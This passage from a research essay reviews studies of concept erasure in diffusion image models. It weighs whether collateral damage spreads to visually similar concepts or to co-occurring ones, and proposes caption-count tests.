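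The damage also appears in FLUX, a newer model with a different design. ESD preserved only 36 to 41 percent for the neighbours of "dog", "cat" and "castle", but at least 95 percent for unrelated concepts. The researchers found no overlap between the five original targets and their neighbours in T5, FLUX's text encoder. Damage to look-alikes therefore does not require overlap in the text encoder, and could come from the part of the model that draws the picture.

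### The jockey and the donkey

Wang and colleagues did use co-occurrence, but to test whether an edited model would still draw the target when the prompt didn't name it. They searched the captions of LAION, the collection Qu and Xie also used, for words associated with each target. For "horse", they found "jockey", "stable", "saddle", "racetrack" and "polo". They then wrote prompts that used these words without mentioning a horse.

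The unedited model drew a recognisable horse for 75.5 percent of these prompts. After ESD, it still did so for 33.5 percent, and after STEREO for 7.5 percent. ESD had changed the model's response to the word "horse", but other words could still produce a horse. Photographs of jockeys at racetracks usually contain horses, so the model has learned to draw a horse when a prompt mentions jockeys or racetracks, even if it doesn't ask for one.

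Erasing horses can also damage donkeys, because they look like horses. The model presumably draws a donkey's legs and ears with many of the same internal components it uses for a horse's, and an edit strong enough to block every way of producing a horse disrupts those components. In the study's example pictures, the model edited with ESD still draws donkeys properly, but it also draws a horse when asked for a jockey. STEREO prevents the horse from appearing but ruins the donkey.

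The study checked the pictures from the jockey prompts only for horses, not for jockeys. STEREO cut the share with horses from 75.5 to 7.5 percent, so it must have changed what most of these prompts produce. The new pictures might show a jockey alone, a jockey on some other animal, or no jockey at all. The study therefore doesn't establish that damage spreads only through second-order similarity, or that first-order association does no more than let an erased concept return.

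The researchers generated 195 such pictures for "horse" with each model. Searching these for jockeys and saddles, and the castle pictures for knights and drawbridges, would test damage to first-order associates without another erasure run. The classifier would need new labels, however, because its list of 65 concepts doesn't include "jockey".

### Comparing the two kinds of neighbour

*Erasing More Than Intended*, by Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that covers more than 100 concepts and measures both kinds of damage. To test look-alikes, the researchers erased an object such as a cat and checked others such as tigers. To test concepts that appear together, they erased one half of a familiar pair, such as the sun from "sun and moon", and checked the other half. They used the same five erasure methods in both tests and used CLIP to judge whether each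 picture showed the right thing. One of the methods, Receler, trains small added components to remove the target.

| Method | Accuracy on look-alikes | Accuracy on the other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The average loss is 16 points for look-alikes and 19 points for pairs. The difference is too small to mean much, since each average covers only ten erased concepts and most of the gap comes from Receler. But the loss for pairs is evidence that erasing a concept damages more than its look-alikes.

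However, familiar pairs can also look alike, so they do not isolate first-order association. The sun and the moon are both bright discs in the sky, so an edit could spread from one to the other through their appearance. A pair such as "horse and jockey", which appear together but look different, would be a better test. EraseBench also tests only concepts related to the target, so these figures do not show how much the edit would have degraded unrelated concepts.

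Artists' styles lost even more, an average of 29 points across the five methods. With artists, it is especially hard to separate appearing together from looking alike. Van Gogh and Cézanne, for example, painted in related styles, and people who write about one often mention the other.

Another result hints that appearance is only part of the explanation. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased 25 concepts at once: five dog breeds, five large vehicles, five wind instruments, five buildings or parts of buildings, and five devices such as a cassette player. They also tested five related concepts for each group. The table shows how often an image classifier's top five guesses included the right concept before and after erasure with ESD.

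| Erased group | Related concepts tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Chihuahua, Tibetan mastiff, red fox, white wolf, hyena | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Vehicles | Moped, Model T, golf cart, tractor, forklift | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Buildings | Boathouse, greenhouse, cinema, bookshop, restaurant | 97.4% | 77.0% |
| Wind instruments | Organ, grand piano, guitar, drum, cello | 98.8% | 33.4% |
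| Devices | Mobile phone, laptop, television, desktop computer, iPod | 92.0% | 21.6% |

The pianos and other instruments lost far more points than the Chihuahua did, even though a Chihuahua looks more like a spaniel than a grand piano looks like an oboe. The instruments also lost more than the groups of unrelated animals and objects, which lost between 2 and 35 points. Bui and colleagues' own method, AGE, produced the same pattern to a lesser degree.

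Co-occurrence could explain the losses for instruments, which appear together in orchestras and in captions about music. But instruments also belong to the same category, and a musician holds or sits at most of them, so either of those links might be responsible instead. The losses for devices are harder to explain by co-occurrence, because few photographs show a cassette player next to a laptop. The edit also aimed at 25 targets at once, and the damage may have spread differently than it does from one target.

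### Local, lopsided and fragile

When Bui and colleagues erased the 25 concepts one at a time, the damage was mostly local. They drew 500 pictures of every concept after each erasure and measured

Δ(a, b) = score on b before erasing a − score on b after erasing a

Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, badly damaged the other dogs but left most vehicles, buildings and instruments almost unchanged. The researchers had grouped concepts that a classifier confused with one another. For example, the classifier included the Clumber spaniel among its ten best guesses for 315 of 500 pictures of English springers. The result therefore shows that damage spreads to look-alikes, but it provides little evidence about concepts that appear together, because the study was not designed to include them.

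Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first, which PMI alone cannot predict. Edits may be stronger for some targets than for others, which would produce some asymmetry even if the link between the concepts were symmetric.

In the older model, "oboe" and "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells, were exceptions to the local pattern. They lost accuracy no matter what the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift, guns and nudity. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the sensitive concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". The models had drawn these concepts poorly even before the erasures. In the older model, "oboe" and "bell cote" had scored about 60 percent, while most other concepts scored nearly 100.

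Bui and colleagues do not explain this sensitivity. It resembles Jin and Ren's finding that a language model easily forgets some documents no matter what it learns next. Perhaps the image model represents these concepts only weakly, so almost any change to its parameters disturbs them. If so, a forecast that used only a concept's original score might predict the damage to oboes well without any information about the target.

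Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect of distance on a larger scale. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". Accuracy on the concepts that should have been kept fell from about 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent across six erasure methods. It fell more for prompts closer to the target, whether they measured closeness by CLIP's text embeddings or by the number of differing attributes.

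Their examples show how hard it is to separate the effects of appearance and wording. After the methods erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair, which looks like a blue couch but also shares the word "blue" in the prompt. Language models similarly got worse at answering questions worded like the forgotten ones. When the researchers erased "food", the model still drew pizza, which suggests that some edits affect a word more than the things it refers to.

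Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object makes its attributes more likely to spread to another object in the same prompt. They asked for an erased object with an attribute alongside an object to be kept, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Before erasure, the attribute spread to the second object in about 35 percent of pictures. Afterwards, it did so in 52 to 62 percent. In one example the model drew a wooden bird, apparently applying "wooden" to the bird because the bench had been erased. The objects shared a prompt, but the study did not test whether the damage is worse for objects that often share a caption.

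### What caption counts would have to add

For now, the image evidence favours visual similarity over co-occurrence as a predictor of damage. Only visual similarity has been compared with unrelated controls across many erasure methods, and the difference was large. The evidence for co-occurrence is weaker, mainly because most studies did not select neighbours by how often they appear with the erased concept. The familiar pairs in EraseBench lost about as much as the look-alikes, so a fair test could still find that both matter.

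Such a test could use the same four kinds of neighbour as the one proposed for words. For "horse", these might be ponies, zebras (which probably share few captions with horses), jockeys and cacti. If unlearning "horse" damages the model's images of jockeys more than its images of cacti, appearing together matters even for concepts that don't look alike. If it damages images of zebras as much as those of ponies, appearing together adds little to the damage when concepts already look alike.

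Image models are well suited to this test because large collections of captions are public. A researcher could start with the experiment by Bui and colleagues, who erased each of 25 concepts and tested the other 24, giving 600 ordered pairs. The researcher could count how often each pair shares a caption, then check whether those counts explain any of the damage that visual similarity and general fragility do not. Few of the pairs are good equivalents of the horse and jockey, however, so new concepts would make a stronger test.

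The choice of co-occurrence measure could change which concepts are predicted to be most at risk. Suppose people appear in 30 percent of all pictures and in every nude picture. The PMI of "person" and "nudity" is then log₂(1/0.30), or 1.7 bits. If saunas appear in 0.01 percent of all pictures but 0.5 percent of nude ones, their PMI with nudity is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.6 bits. PMI would therefore rank saunas as more at risk than people, although STEREO almost erased the concept of people.

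The probability that best predicts losses from missing data, here P(nudity | person), would also fail to predict STEREO's damage to "person". Only a tiny share of pictures of people are nude, so a model retrained without the nude ones would still draw people well. By the retraining standard, nearly all of that damage is therefore collateral. The reverse probability, P(person | nudity), is 1, so it does single out "person". It may be the right measure for methods like STEREO, which learn what to suppress from pictures of the target and could suppress whatever those pictures always contain.

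Captions would show only part of this link, because people usually caption a photograph of a person with "woman", "model" or a name rather than "person". Counting the objects that a detector finds in the training pictures would better measure what appears together.
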